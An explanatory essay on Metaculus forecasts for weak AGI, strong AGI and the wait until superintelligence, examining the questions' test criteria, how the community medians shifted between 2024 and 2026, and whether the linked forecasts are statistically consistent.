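# From weak AGI to human-level AI: what the milestone implies and how to read linked forecasts

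## The forecasting questions and the gap between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that can reason and solve problems across the same broad range as a person, unlike a chess or translation program, which does one job. No definition satisfies everyone. Superintelligence is AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at essentially every task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

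Researchers have disagreed for years about how long takeoff would last. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* splits the question into how much more capable than humans AI can become and how much time and money getting there would take. Bostrom in 2014 and Yudkowsky in 2008 argued that a fast takeoff was possible, and both described hypothetical AIs that quickly came to dominate humanity. Anderson in 2010 and Lawrence in 2016 argued that the world is too complex for anyone to predict very far ahead, which limits what extra intelligence can achieve. If takeoff is short, a government that waits for AGI before it prepares for superintelligence will have little time left.

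Some of the most cited numbers on the subject come from Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events. Four of its questions matter here:

- The **weak-AGI question** is about the date of the first "weakly general" AI system.
- The **strong-AGI question** is about the date of the first "general" AI system, with harder tests.
- The **gap question** is about the number of months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI.
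- The **oracle question** is about the number of months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions.

These questions are linked, so the answer to one limits what the answers to the others can be, and readers can check the forecasts against each other. Several readers did and found the forecasts odd, because the crowd seemed to expect a longer wait for a merely general AI than for a superintelligent one.

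### How Metaculus arrives at a number

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, where anyone can sign up and forecast. Users answer a yes-or-no question by entering a probability. For a question about a date or a quantity, they draw a curve that spreads probability over the possible answers, and they can build it from up to five humps. Someone who thinks that AGI will come either next year or not for decades can give each possibility its own hump.

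Metaculus then combines everyone's forecasts into a community prediction, which is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. A median is the middle value when the forecasts are sorted from lowest to highest. In an example from Metaculus, three users put the chance of an event at 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. The average would be about 53%, because the lowest forecast pulls it down. The median would still be 60% if the third user entered 2% instead of 20%.

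The median of a date forecast is the day by which the event has an even chance of having happened. The lower quartile is the day by which that chance reaches one quarter, and the upper quartile is the day by which it reaches three quarters. In the latest reading, from autumn 2026, the weak-AGI question on Metaculus had a median of 3 September 2027, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. Half of the probability lay between the quartiles, and a quarter lay after 1 November 2029.

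Metaculus is not a prediction market, though people often call it one. As Metaculus explains in *Less Noise, More Truth*, its forecasters buy no shares and stake no money. They compete for places on accuracy leaderboards and for tournament prizes, and many simply like being right. On a market, a trader who spots two prices that cannot both be right can profit by buying one and selling the other, which pulls the prices together. Metaculus has no equivalent trades to pull linked forecasts together. Even when it puts several mutually exclusive outcomes on one page, it computes a separate figure for each and does not force the figures to add up to 100%.

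*Metaculus and medians* makes a related complaint that forecasters cannot size their bets, so someone who is bluffing counts as much as an expert who would happily bet a fortune. The same discussion also makes the fair point that giving each user one vote and taking the median mostly shuts out people who enter absurd numbers. This protects each forecast from its own outliers but does not keep two forecasts consistent with each other.

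### Two definitions of AGI

Anthony posed the weak-AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, in January 2020. The strong-AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, opened that August. Each question has four tests, and one system must pass all four. The table lists the tests as Chris Leong copied them in *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post from early 2024.

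| | Weak-AGI question | Strong-AGI question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio files |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Score at least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
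| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark at the first answer |
| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions |

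In a Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and tries to tell whether it is a person. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot competition based on this test. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges know that their job is to identify the machine, and they ask questions chosen to favour the human participants. A Winograd schema is a sentence in which grammar alone doesn't show what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader needs common sense to know that "it" is the trophy. The SAT is an American university entrance exam, and APPS is a collection of programming problems.

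The tests also differ in which people they use as the standard. An early version of the weak-AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, uses tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. The strong-AGI tests need only be within reach of "at least some humans", according to the copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. They include a broad battery of expert questions and programming problems from job interviews, and few people could do well on both. The strong-AGI question also requires a robot, or at least software that can run one, while a system could pass every weak-AGI test without touching a physical object.

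Both questions require a "single unified" system. Under the weak-AGI wording on Metaculus, the system should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while it plays the game. This requirement is meant to rule out four specialist programs behind a single interface.

A question "resolves" when Metaculus declares its answer. Under the early text of the weak-AGI question, either somebody must demonstrate a system that meets the criteria, or the developers must state confidently and credibly that an existing system can meet them. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. For the strong-AGI question, a single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the model car, and Metaculus staff judge whether the Turing test was well designed.

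Metaculus resolves the questions by their written criteria, which it compares to a legal contract, so a system that passes three of the tests but never attempts the fourth leaves the question open. Its administrators are reluctant to change a question's meaning while it is open, because that would be unfair to people who have already forecast. The answer to the weak-AGI question is the day someone first publicly described the successful system and its capabilities, even if the judgment comes much later. Forecasters can therefore sensibly put some probability on dates that have already passed, which helps explain the lower quartile of 23 September 2026 in the autumn 2026 reading.

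### Two questions about the wait

The questions about waiting times have attracted far fewer forecasters. Metaculus user casens posted the gap question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, on 30 December 2021. By autumn 2026 it had 357 forecasters, compared with about 1,800 for the weak-AGI question and 1,900 for the strong-AGI question. Matthew Barnett posted the oracle question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, in May 2020, and it had 240 forecasters in late October 2025.

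The gap question's scale runs from 0.033 months, about a day, to 600 months, or fifty years, and users can also put probability beyond either end. In July 2025 the Metaculus community prediction was 12.1% for a wait of more than fifty years and 1.2% for less than a day. The oracle question's scale starts at the same point but stops at 360 months, or thirty years. Early in 2025 Metaculus forecasters put 14.6% above that limit and 3.1% below a day. A few forecasters evidently think weak AGI and a superintelligent oracle could be practically the same event, and a larger group think more than thirty years could separate them.

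An oracle should come no later than a full superintelligence, since an AI that matches the best humans at everything can also answer questions. The medians are consistent with that order. In late October 2025, they were 22.4 months for the oracle question and 32.6 months for the gap question, according to casens's question page.

The start and end points of the gap are less clear. Leong checked the gap question and reported that it used the same definition of strong AI as the strong-AGI question, but he was unsure which definition of weak AI it used. If the gap starts at a milestone other than the four weak-AGI tests, then the gap forecast and the difference between the weak-AGI and strong-AGI dates measure different things. The end point is also somewhat doubtful, because the gap question's title includes the word "superintelligent", and a system could build the model car and pass the other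 three strong-AGI tests while remaining well short of the best human scientists, surgeons or novelists.

Scoring gives users only a weak incentive to forecast carefully on either question, because Metaculus scores a forecast only once the question resolves. The gap question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2200. That date is a formality, and the question could resolve much sooner, but a user who enters a careless forecast today may not lose points for it for a long time.

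### What the forecasts have been

The table below gives the medians at eight points between early 2024 and autumn 2026. The early 2024 figures come from Leong's post, and the rest are Metaculus readings. The "Months between dates" column is the strong-AGI median minus the weak-AGI median, rounded to the nearest month. A dash marks a missing reading.

| Reading | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Months between dates | Gap question (months) | Oracle question (months) |
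|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 14 Apr 2026 | 26 Jan 2031 | 57 | 25.8 | – |
| Late 2024 | 21 Oct 2027 | 31 Jul 2032 | 57 | 42.2 | 19.7 |
| Summer 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 | Jul 2032 | 63 | 29.9 | – |
| Late October 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 | 68 | 32.8 | 22.4 |
| Spring 2026 | Apr 2028 | Aug 2032 | 52 | 34.5 | – |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 | Feb 2033 | 56 | – | – |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 Aug 2028 | Oct 2032 | 50 | – | – |
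| Autumn 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 8 Nov 2030 | 38 | 28.1 | – |

None of the questions had resolved by the autumn 2026 reading. The weak-AGI and strong-AGI questions were still open to forecasts, and neither waiting-time question can have an answer before weak AGI arrives.

The median Metaculus forecast for weak AGI has moved back and forth. It stood at April 2026 early in 2024, and by late 2024 it had moved a year and a half later. It was back to April 2027 at the end of August 2025, then moved to August 2028 by the following July. Within a few months it came forward by almost a year. Any single reading quoted as the Metaculus community's forecast was therefore soon out of date.

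The strong-AGI date moved even more in 2026. On 20 June the median on Metaculus was February 2033, and by autumn it was November 2030, more than two years earlier. Most of the change since the previous autumn came from forecasters giving up on very late dates. In late October 2025, the quartiles beside Anthony's question were October 2028 and June 2045. By autumn 2026, the quartiles on Metaculus were March 2028, about seven months earlier, and October 2036, almost nine years earlier.

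The median forecast for the gap has stayed fairly steady in these readings, between 26 and 42 months, but the spread around it is wide. The quartiles were 12 and 142 months in November 2024, on the page of casens's question. On Metaculus, they were 8 and 120 months in July 2025 and 8.45 and 117 in autumn 2026. The middle half of the latest forecast therefore runs from less than nine months to almost ten years, which is wide enough to include both a very fast takeoff and a slow one. The difference between a median of 33 months and one of 28 is small compared with that range.

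### How readers noticed the mismatch

When the strong-AGI median was still 2038, a forum reader noticed that the forecasts implied about eleven years between weak and strong AGI, but about ten months between the first AGI and superintelligence. The reader asked whether there was some misunderstanding. Someone replied that it did look like an inconsistency, and that it had persisted even though people had pointed it out at least twice before.

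The exchange turned into an argument about whether such forecasts are worth anything. One participant objected that nobody had shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, especially for an event without precedent. Another answered that he would still trust Metaculus over a newspaper op-ed or his Twitter feed on subjects he knew little about. Both positions are reasonable, but being better than an op-ed is a low standard for a forecast that people use to plan.

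Early in 2024 Leong found the same mismatch in a milder form. He subtracted the weak-AGI median from the strong-AGI median and got about 57 months, while the forecast on the gap question was just under 26. Adding 26 months to the weak-AGI date of April 2026 gives June 2028, so the crowd appeared to expect superintelligence two and a half years before a system that could pass the strong-AGI tests. That order is backwards if the terms have their ordinary meanings, since a superintelligent AI should pass those tests easily.

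Leong's readers offered several explanations. One suggested that the pool of forecasters was too small and too poorly motivated to remove the mismatch. He described it as unexploited arbitrage, a loose comparison because nobody could have made money from it on Metaculus. Others thought that different people were answering the different questions, or that users forgot to update old forecasts. The most technical reply was that the median gap need not equal the difference between the median dates, even if the same people answered all three questions and each of them was perfectly consistent. It takes some arithmetic to check whether this is enough to make the forecasts consistent.

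The mismatch has shrunk since then, mainly because the strong-AGI date moved closer. In late October 2025 the two dates were 68 months apart and the gap forecast was 33 months. By autumn 2026 those figures had fallen to 38 and 28 months. Adding the gap forecast to the weak-AGI date now puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for strong AGI, so the order is still backwards.

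Two questions remain, and they are easy to confuse. The first is whether the arrival of a system that passes the weak-AGI tests would be a good reason to expect far more capable systems soon afterwards. The second is how much to trust a few hundred volunteers who forecast a wait of 28 months. The crowd could be right about a short wait for poor reasons, or it could reason carefully and still be wrong.

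## What the tests in the two AGI questions show about generality

People could have three reasons to expect strong AGI once a system passes the weak-AGI tests. The link could be logical, meaning that any system that can pass the weak-AGI tests must also be able to pass the strong-AGI tests. It could be statistical. If success on both sets of tests depends on one broad ability, a system with enough of it to pass the easier tests is probably close to passing the harder ones. Or the link could be causal, with the first system helping researchers build the second.

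The logical link is the easiest to check, because only the wording of the tests matters. It fails in both directions.

### Neither set of tests contains the other

A system could pass all four weak-AGI tests without knowing any law or medicine or being able to control a robot or write a program. Such a system would fail most of the strong-AGI tests.

The strong-AGI question could resolve before the weak-AGI question because it includes neither the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* nor a Winograd test. A system could build the model car, get through two hours with hostile judges, and do well on the expert questions and programming problems, but the weak-AGI question would stay open until someone had that system play the game.

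Some of the harder tests seem to cover easier ones. A system that can convince hostile judges for two hours that it is human should manage a shorter conversation in text. In mathematics, though, passing the harder test no longer guarantees passing the easier one. The dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, usually called MMLU, contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, five of which are mathematics or statistics. The wording that Manifold copied required at least 75% in every subject, so a system had to be competent at school mathematics. Metaculus has since removed that condition. In the copy of 15 March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a system needs only a 90% average across the subjects. A system that got every mathematics and statistics question wrong and 99% of the rest right would average just over 90%. Such a system would be very unusual, but it would pass this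 test and fail the SAT.

Metaculus made the change sometime after early 2024. Forecasts for strong AGI made in early 2024 and in 2026 therefore refer to slightly different tests, and the newer version is a little easier.

When forecasters put weak AGI about three years before strong AGI, they are judging which systems companies will build and which tests people will choose to run. They may be right, but the wording of the two questions does not guarantee that order, so a careful forecaster would leave some probability for the reverse.

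### How the eight tests stand

One system has to pass all four tests in a question, so the date depends on the last test that AI becomes able to pass. Once AI can pass the other three, further progress on them doesn't bring that date forward.

Two older forecasts illustrate how much this matters. Metaculus' community prediction closed at 60% for *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* and at 70% for *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, which had a 2025 deadline. Suppose for simplicity that the deadlines were the same. If the two results were independent, the chance of both would be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. If every system that passed the Turing test also passed the exam, the chance would be 60%. Adding the other two weak-AGI tests could only lower these figures, by an amount that depends on how strongly success on each test is correlated with success on the others.

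The table is current as of autumn 2026. Entries marked "Not assessed" give no verdict on current systems and don't imply that those systems fail.

| Question | Test | Status | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Turing test of the Loebner silver type | Arguably met, by GPT-4.5 in 2025 | The contest no longer runs, so somebody has to stage an equivalent |
| Weak AGI | Winograd schemas | Not assessed | Very little, since standard datasets exist |
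| Weak AGI | SAT mathematics from images | Not assessed | The developer has to vouch for the training data |
| Weak AGI | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Open | The limits on playing time and on what the system receives |
| Strong AGI | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Not assessed | Somebody has to organise it, and Metaculus staff have to accept the design |
| Strong AGI | MMLU | Not assessed | Very little, since anyone can run the questions |
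| Strong AGI | APPS programming problems | Not assessed | Only the first answer counts |
| Strong AGI | Model car | Not assessed | The developer needs a capable robot and a reason to try |

In a 2025 Turing test run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people tried to tell a human from an AI in conversation. Participants picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had prompted to act human, as the real person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A trader in a Manifold market took this as strong evidence that AI could pass a full Turing test or soon would, but noted that the conversations lasted only five minutes. That market required at least two hours, as the strong-AGI question does.

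Whether five minutes is enough for the weak-AGI question is a matter of interpretation. The criteria refer to a test "of the type" that would win the Loebner silver medal, and nobody can now enter the contest itself. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which depended on an actual award, opened in September 2021 and resolved as "Ambiguous" about a month later. Its five forecasters had given a Metaculus median of July 2031. The weak-AGI question avoids this problem by accepting an equivalent test, but somebody still has to run one and persuade the question's judges that it counts.

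Commercial chatbots are also poorly suited to a Turing test. A judge can ask for help with a chemical weapon and get a polite refusal in words no human participant would use. A developer could probably train a version that behaves more like a person, but has little reason to except to pass a Turing test. The test could therefore remain unpassed after the underlying ability exists.

Forecasters seem to expect something other than the harder Turing test to delay strong AGI most. In October 2025, the median forecast from 175 Metaculus users was that an AI would first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test in May 2029. The median for strong AGI at the time was June 2033. Different people answered the two questions, and the two Turing tests may not match exactly, but the four-year gap suggests that many forecasters expected another test, most likely the model car, to take longer.

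The SAT test limits how many exams can be in the training data, which is hard to verify. Developers train large models on enormous amounts of text from the web and rarely publish a full list of it. A model could get a perfect score and nobody outside the company could confirm that it qualified. A credible statement from the company could settle the matter, if the company had counted the exams and was willing to make one.

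The Winograd test is simpler. It can use WinoGrande, a large public set of Winograd-style sentences, or any comparable set on which people score at least 90%. MMLU and APPS are also public, and a developer can run them without judges or special equipment.

One of the four tests in the weak-AGI question is the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player collects keys and avoids traps across many rooms. The game awards points so rarely that a program learning by trial and error may play for a long time without any sign of progress. In 2018, OpenAI reported a system that usually beat human players. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans*, the system's best version found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally all 24. The system only played games, so it could not have taken the other three tests. The weak-AGI question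 also limits play to 100 hours.

General-purpose models have since become much better at games. In September 2026 a hobbyist known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, play the 3D puzzle game *Portal* from start to finish. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* that the game stayed paused while the model thought before sending each sequence of inputs. The model spent most of the 24 hours thinking, and the video lasts about two hours with the pauses cut out.

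The pauses might not disqualify a similar run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, because the weak-AGI test allows the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play. It would be harder to defend giving the system its character's position, as Astra's setup did, because the test restricts the system to visual inputs and standard controls. The word "learn" in the test raises another problem, because guides to famous old games are all over the web, and a model that has read one hasn't obviously learned the game by playing it. CozyBlaze sensibly does not want anyone to treat the *Portal* run as a benchmark.

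An older forum post, summarised by Longterm Wiki, found AI systems closest to passing the language and reasoning tests and further behind on robotics and coding. The post dates from the time of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, so it is too old to be evidence about coding in 2026. Its point about robotics is still relevant because the model car test is the only one of the eight that depends on hardware, so a company that makes only software could leave the strong-AGI question unresolved indefinitely.

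### Why the weak-AGI date moved later

Between early 2024 and July 2026, the median date for weak AGI moved about 28 months later, from April 2026 to August 2028, even though AI was improving quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by early September 2026, Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that are new to the system.

The median shifted by about 17 months between early 2024 and the autumn 2026 reading, but the exact size of the shift is not very meaningful because the median moved back and forth in between.

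For most of the period from March 2023 to autumn 2026, the Metaculus crowd expected weak AGI in roughly two years, so the forecast date kept moving later. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, found the median a little over two years away in March 2023. It was still a little over two years away in early 2024, two years away in October 2025, and a little over two again in July 2026. The exceptions were late 2024, when it was about three years away, and autumn 2026, when it had dropped to about one.

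A simple model produces this pattern. Suppose forecasters think there is a 2.7% chance each month that somebody will publicly pass the last remaining test. The chance that nobody passes within 25 months is 0.973^25, or about one half, so the median is 25 months away. If a month goes by without a pass and forecasters keep the same 2.7%, the median is still 25 months away, so the median date moves a month later. After 28 such months, the date is 28 months later, even though forecasters are no more pessimistic about the next month.

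What needs explaining, then, is why better AI did not raise that monthly chance by more. There are four plausible reasons.

The most direct explanation outside observers give for why the weak-AGI question is still open is a single difficult test. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay about an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, identifies that test as the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to the essay, the question has seemed "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 and DeepMind released the game-playing system Agent57. The essay also found that OpenAI's agent struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours, which would be a handicap in most video games.

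Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, a date that has since passed with the question still open. One trader bet against the milestone because of two technicalities in the wording, the *Montezuma's Revenge* test and the requirement for a unified system. OpenAI had a program that could explore the game in 2018, and developers later had language models that could hold a conversation, but the question requires both abilities in one system.

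Stale forecasts do not easily explain why the median date keeps moving later. Forecasts last updated in 2023, when the median was about mid-2025, would pull the current median earlier. Forecasts from before then might pull it later, but Metaculus gives forecasts less and less weight as they age, so that effect should shrink.

Doubt about AI probably played some part. titotal, a commenter on Leong's 2023 post, predicted no AGI within ten years. He expected deep learning to disappoint in fields that lack huge datasets or where mistakes cause serious harm. Another reader wrote in November 2025 that the prediction still looked good. The strong-AGI date also slipped by more than a year and a half between early 2024 and July 2026, and *Montezuma's Revenge* can't have caused that, because the strong-AGI question doesn't include it.

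On the other hand, the upper quartile of Metaculus's weak-AGI forecast moved earlier. It was June 2032 when the question had 1,516 forecasters, June 2030 in August 2025, when it had 1,674, and November 2029 in autumn 2026. If forecasters had increasingly doubted that AI could ever pass the tests, the upper quartile should have moved later. The comments and these figures are consistent with forecasters who thought the abilities were close and were waiting for somebody to meet an awkward set of conditions.

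Some Metaculus users, however, appear to be forecasting AGI as they imagine it, while others forecast the tests, so the median mixes the two. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" that might change a forecast and vote on them. In October 2025, none of the top five on Anthony's weak-AGI question mentioned any of the four tests. A Chinese war over Taiwan led with 27 votes, followed by an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, evidently a joke, with 22. The list for strong AGI in Longterm Wiki has the same gap. War over Taiwan had 84 votes and strong American regulation had 52, and the model car was not among the top eight.

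### Whether passing the tests would show general ability

In the discussion under Leong's 2023 post, a reader asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI, since Microsoft researchers had already claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald replied that the forecasting question was about specific criteria, and quoted them. David Mathers argued that these criteria don't require a system to automate all labour or scientific research. He called them technical benchmarks that matter little in themselves, but that people presume go along with the abilities that do matter.

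Critics on the same forum also argue that all eight tests are fairly short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to carry out projects that take several weeks, which make up most of an office worker's job. They also say a developer could train one network on exam problems, Winograd sentences and *Montezuma's Revenge*, perhaps to get headlines for its "AGI". That network might be no better than its rivals at anything else.

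Defenders of the questions reply that the tests deliberately differ and that a single system has to pass them all. A system that can chat like a person, solve exam problems from a picture and learn a difficult game can probably do many things that nobody tested. This is a good reply to the worry about four specialist programs behind one interface, but a weaker one to the worry about special training, because a developer could still train a single system specifically for these tests.

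A pass is therefore weaker evidence of generality if a narrow system could easily have achieved it. Suppose that before the test, people think a system is equally likely to be broadly able or specially prepared. If a broadly able system would certainly pass and a specially prepared one would pass half the time, a pass moves the odds of broad ability from 1:1 to only 2:1. If the specially prepared system would pass one time in twenty, the odds become 20:1. These numbers are invented, but they show why the system's history matters as much as its score. A pass by a model that learned the game without special preparation would be much better evidence than a pass by one whose developer had spent six months on Atari.

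The order in which systems pass the tests matters too. By the time the weak-AGI question resolves, AI systems may have been good at conversation and exams for years. People will already have taken those abilities into account, so the new information will mostly be about the last test. If that test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, the news could still be significant, because it is the only weak-AGI test that gives a system limited time to learn something new. If the last obstacle is a company confirming how many SAT exams it used in training, we will learn almost nothing from the milestone about what comes next.

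A few forecasters have treated passing even one of the tests as a strong sign that AGI is near. In October 2025, the median forecast of 41 Metaculus users was that an AGI system would be developed 1.3 years after the first pass of a silver Turing test, with quartiles of about 1.1 and 2.5 years. If the GPT-4.5 result of March 2025 counts as a pass, the 1.3 years ended in July 2026 with the strong-AGI question still open. This is only weak evidence against relying so heavily on one test, because five-minute conversations may well not count and the upper quartile has not yet passed.

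The strong-AGI tests may have the same weakness. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, though only a handful of people had traded on it. The question's creator will resolve it to "yes" if it would be absurd to call the system that passes the tests AGI. His rough guide is whether anything fundamental would stop the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war, or whether it would only need more computing power and resources.

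A powerful system can also fail the tests. An AI that could do every office job but could not control a robot would not meet the strong-AGI criteria, yet it would still change the economy enormously. Whether a Metaculus question is open or resolved therefore does not prove how near powerful systems are.

Passing the weak-AGI tests would not show that a system could speed up AI research, because none of them involves programming, let alone designing a better AI. A model that is already an excellent programmer might instead help its developers build the first system that gets through all 24 rooms. Programming, the more important ability, would then have come before weak AGI.

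## Whether the linked forecasts contradict each other

Let W be the number of months until weak AGI, D the number of months from weak AGI to superintelligence, and T the number of months until strong AGI. Superintelligence arrives after W + D months. If every superintelligent system could pass the strong-AGI tests, W + D is always at least T, so the median of W + D must be at least the median of T. The Metaculus forecasts seem inconsistent with this. Whether they are depends on what the questions mean and on whether an earlier weak AGI tends to go with a shorter gap between weak AGI and superintelligence.

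The definitions mostly support the rule. In *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, Leong treated the end point of the gap as strong AGI, which would make W + D equal to T. But the end point is superintelligent AI, which Metaculus defines more strictly. The system must do any task that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, or be able to learn the task within a week. The examples include professional sport, cooking, psychotherapy and science worthy of a Nobel Prize. Such a system could also assemble a model car, as the definition of strong AGI requires.

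Two loopholes could delay the official date of strong AGI, though few forecasters can have had them in mind. The definition lets the system design separate specialist agents, while the strong-AGI question requires a single unified system. A company could also keep a superintelligence secret, and the strong-AGI question resolves only after a public announcement.

The uncertainty about where the gap starts is a bigger problem. If people answering the gap question imagine a system more capable than one that passes the four weak-AGI tests, they would measure the gap from a later point, and adding D to W would give a date that is too early. The calculations below assume that both questions refer to the same milestone.

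### Why medians do not add up

Suppose W is equally likely to be 12, 24 or 60 months, and D is equally likely to be 6, 30 or 120 months. The medians are 24 and 30, which add up to 54. If W and D are independent, there are nine equally likely totals: 18, 30, 42, 54, 66, 90, 132, 144 and 180. The median total is 66 months, a year later than the sum of the medians.

W averages 32 months, D averages 52, and the nine totals average 84, which is the sum of the two. Medians don't add this way because they ignore how far away the extreme values are. Here the long waits are very long, so one long wait, in either W or D, usually pushes the total above 54 even if the other is short.

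The median total also depends on which values of W and D occur together, even when the values of each stay the same. If the shortest W always comes with the shortest D and the longest with the longest, the totals are 18, 54 and 180, and the median total equals the sum of the two medians. If 12 comes with 30, 24 with 6, and 60 with 120, the totals are 42, 30 and 180, and the median falls to 42. If 12 comes with 6, 24 with 120, and 60 with 30, the totals are 18, 144 and 90, and the median rises to 90.

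### The forecasts of summer 2025

Metaculus publishes quartiles for each question, so the same calculation also works with the real forecasts. The table gives months from 31 August 2025. The first two rows come from Anthony's weak-AGI question and casens's gap question, and the last comes from Metaculus's strong-AGI question.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (weak AGI) | 4.3 | 19.6 | 57 |
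| D (gap) | 8.15 | 29.9 | 120 |
| W + D if they rise and fall together | 12 | 50 | 177 |
| W + D if they are independent | 31 | 81 | 221 |
| T (strong AGI) | 27 | 82 | 195 |

Adding the medians gives about 50 months, or October 2029, almost three years before the strong-AGI median of July 2032. This is the mismatch that readers noticed. Adding medians is only right if W and D rise and fall together perfectly, so that the earliest arrival of weak AGI always comes with the fastest takeoff. On that assumption, the forecasts break the rule at all three quartiles.

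Calculating the independent figures requires a complete distribution for W and for D, which three quartiles don't determine. A lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, is a reasonable choice for a waiting time because it is never negative and has a long right tail. A single lognormal can't pass through all three quartiles, so the calculation joins halves of two lognormals at the median. W is 19.6 × e^(sz), where z is a standard normal variable and the spread s is 2.25 below the median and 1.58 above it. D is 29.9 × e^(sz), with spreads of 1.93 and 2.06. Adding W and D numerically as independent variables gives a median total of 81 months, which is the end of May 2032.

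That is one month short of the strong-AGI median, and changing the curve shifts the result by more than a month. A cruder fit, with one spread for each question, gives 88 months instead of 81. So if W and D are independent, the apparent contradiction of almost three years disappears.

Without any assumption about how W and D depend on each other, the quartiles set only loose limits on the median of the total. W has a 75% chance of being above 4.3 months, and D has a 75% chance of being above 8.15. Each fails a quarter of the time, so both hold at least half of the time, and the median of the total must be at least 12 months. By the same argument, the upper quartiles limit it to 177 months at most. Apart from a small chance that weak AGI had already arrived unnoticed, W can't be negative, so the total can't be shorter than D alone. This raises the lower limit to about 30 months. The strong-AGI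 median of 82 months is well within these limits.

### How much tension is left

The wait for weak AGI and the wait from then to human-level AI are unlikely to be completely independent. A war over Taiwan or strict regulation would probably lengthen both. If optimists expect both waits to be short and sceptics expect both to be long, the two will also be correlated in the crowd's combined forecast, even if each forecaster treats them as independent.

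A later weak-AGI date could instead mean a shorter wait for superintelligence afterwards. If the weak-AGI question stays open only because nobody has properly tested a system on *Montezuma's Revenge*, AI will keep improving in the meantime, leaving less progress to be made once somebody does. This probably weakens the correlation without reversing it, though nobody can tell from the published quartiles.

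The next table repeats the calculation for a middle case, with a correlation of 0.5 between the bell curves behind W and D. It also includes the forecasts that Metaculus showed in autumn 2026. The lower quartile for weak AGI had already passed by then, so the calculation for those forecasts treats dates in the past as a wait of zero.

| | Summer 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, if W and D rise and fall together | October 2029 | January 2030 |
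| Superintelligence, with a correlation of 0.5 | Early 2031 | Early 2031 |
| Superintelligence, if W and D are independent | Spring 2032 | Early 2032 |
| Strong AGI | July 2032 | November 2030 |

In summer 2025, the middle case put superintelligence about 16 months before strong AGI. The forecasts did contradict each other, but by half as much as people found by adding medians. By autumn 2026, the middle case put superintelligence about three months after strong AGI, so the contradiction was gone. Only a correlation well above 0.5 would still put superintelligence first, and even a perfect correlation would do so by just ten months.

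The implied date of superintelligence barely moved between the two readings. The tension eased because the strong-AGI median came forward by 20 months.

Even when the forecasts obey the rule, they can imply something quite bold about how soon superintelligence follows strong AGI. In the independent case in summer 2025, each had about an even chance of arriving by mid-2032. Superintelligence can't come first, so almost every future with strong AGI by then must also have superintelligence by then. That leaves little probability for a future in which a system passes the strong-AGI tests in 2028 and superintelligence takes another ten years. Some forecasters may believe this. Others may expect the model-car test to delay the strong-AGI question's resolution until AI is far beyond human level at everything else, which would also bring the two dates together.

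The forecasts for an oracle and a full superintelligence contradict each other more clearly. In late October 2025, the page of casens's gap question listed the oracle question's upper quartile as 159 months. The gap question's upper quartile was 120 months that July and 117 in autumn 2026. Forecasters were giving a full superintelligence roughly a 75% chance of arriving within ten years of weak AGI, but they gave an oracle the same chance over more than thirteen years. An oracle should be at least as likely as a full superintelligence to arrive by any given date. Both waits start at weak AGI, so correlation can't explain the contradiction. The most likely explanation is that the 240 people who answered the oracle question included a larger share of sceptics.

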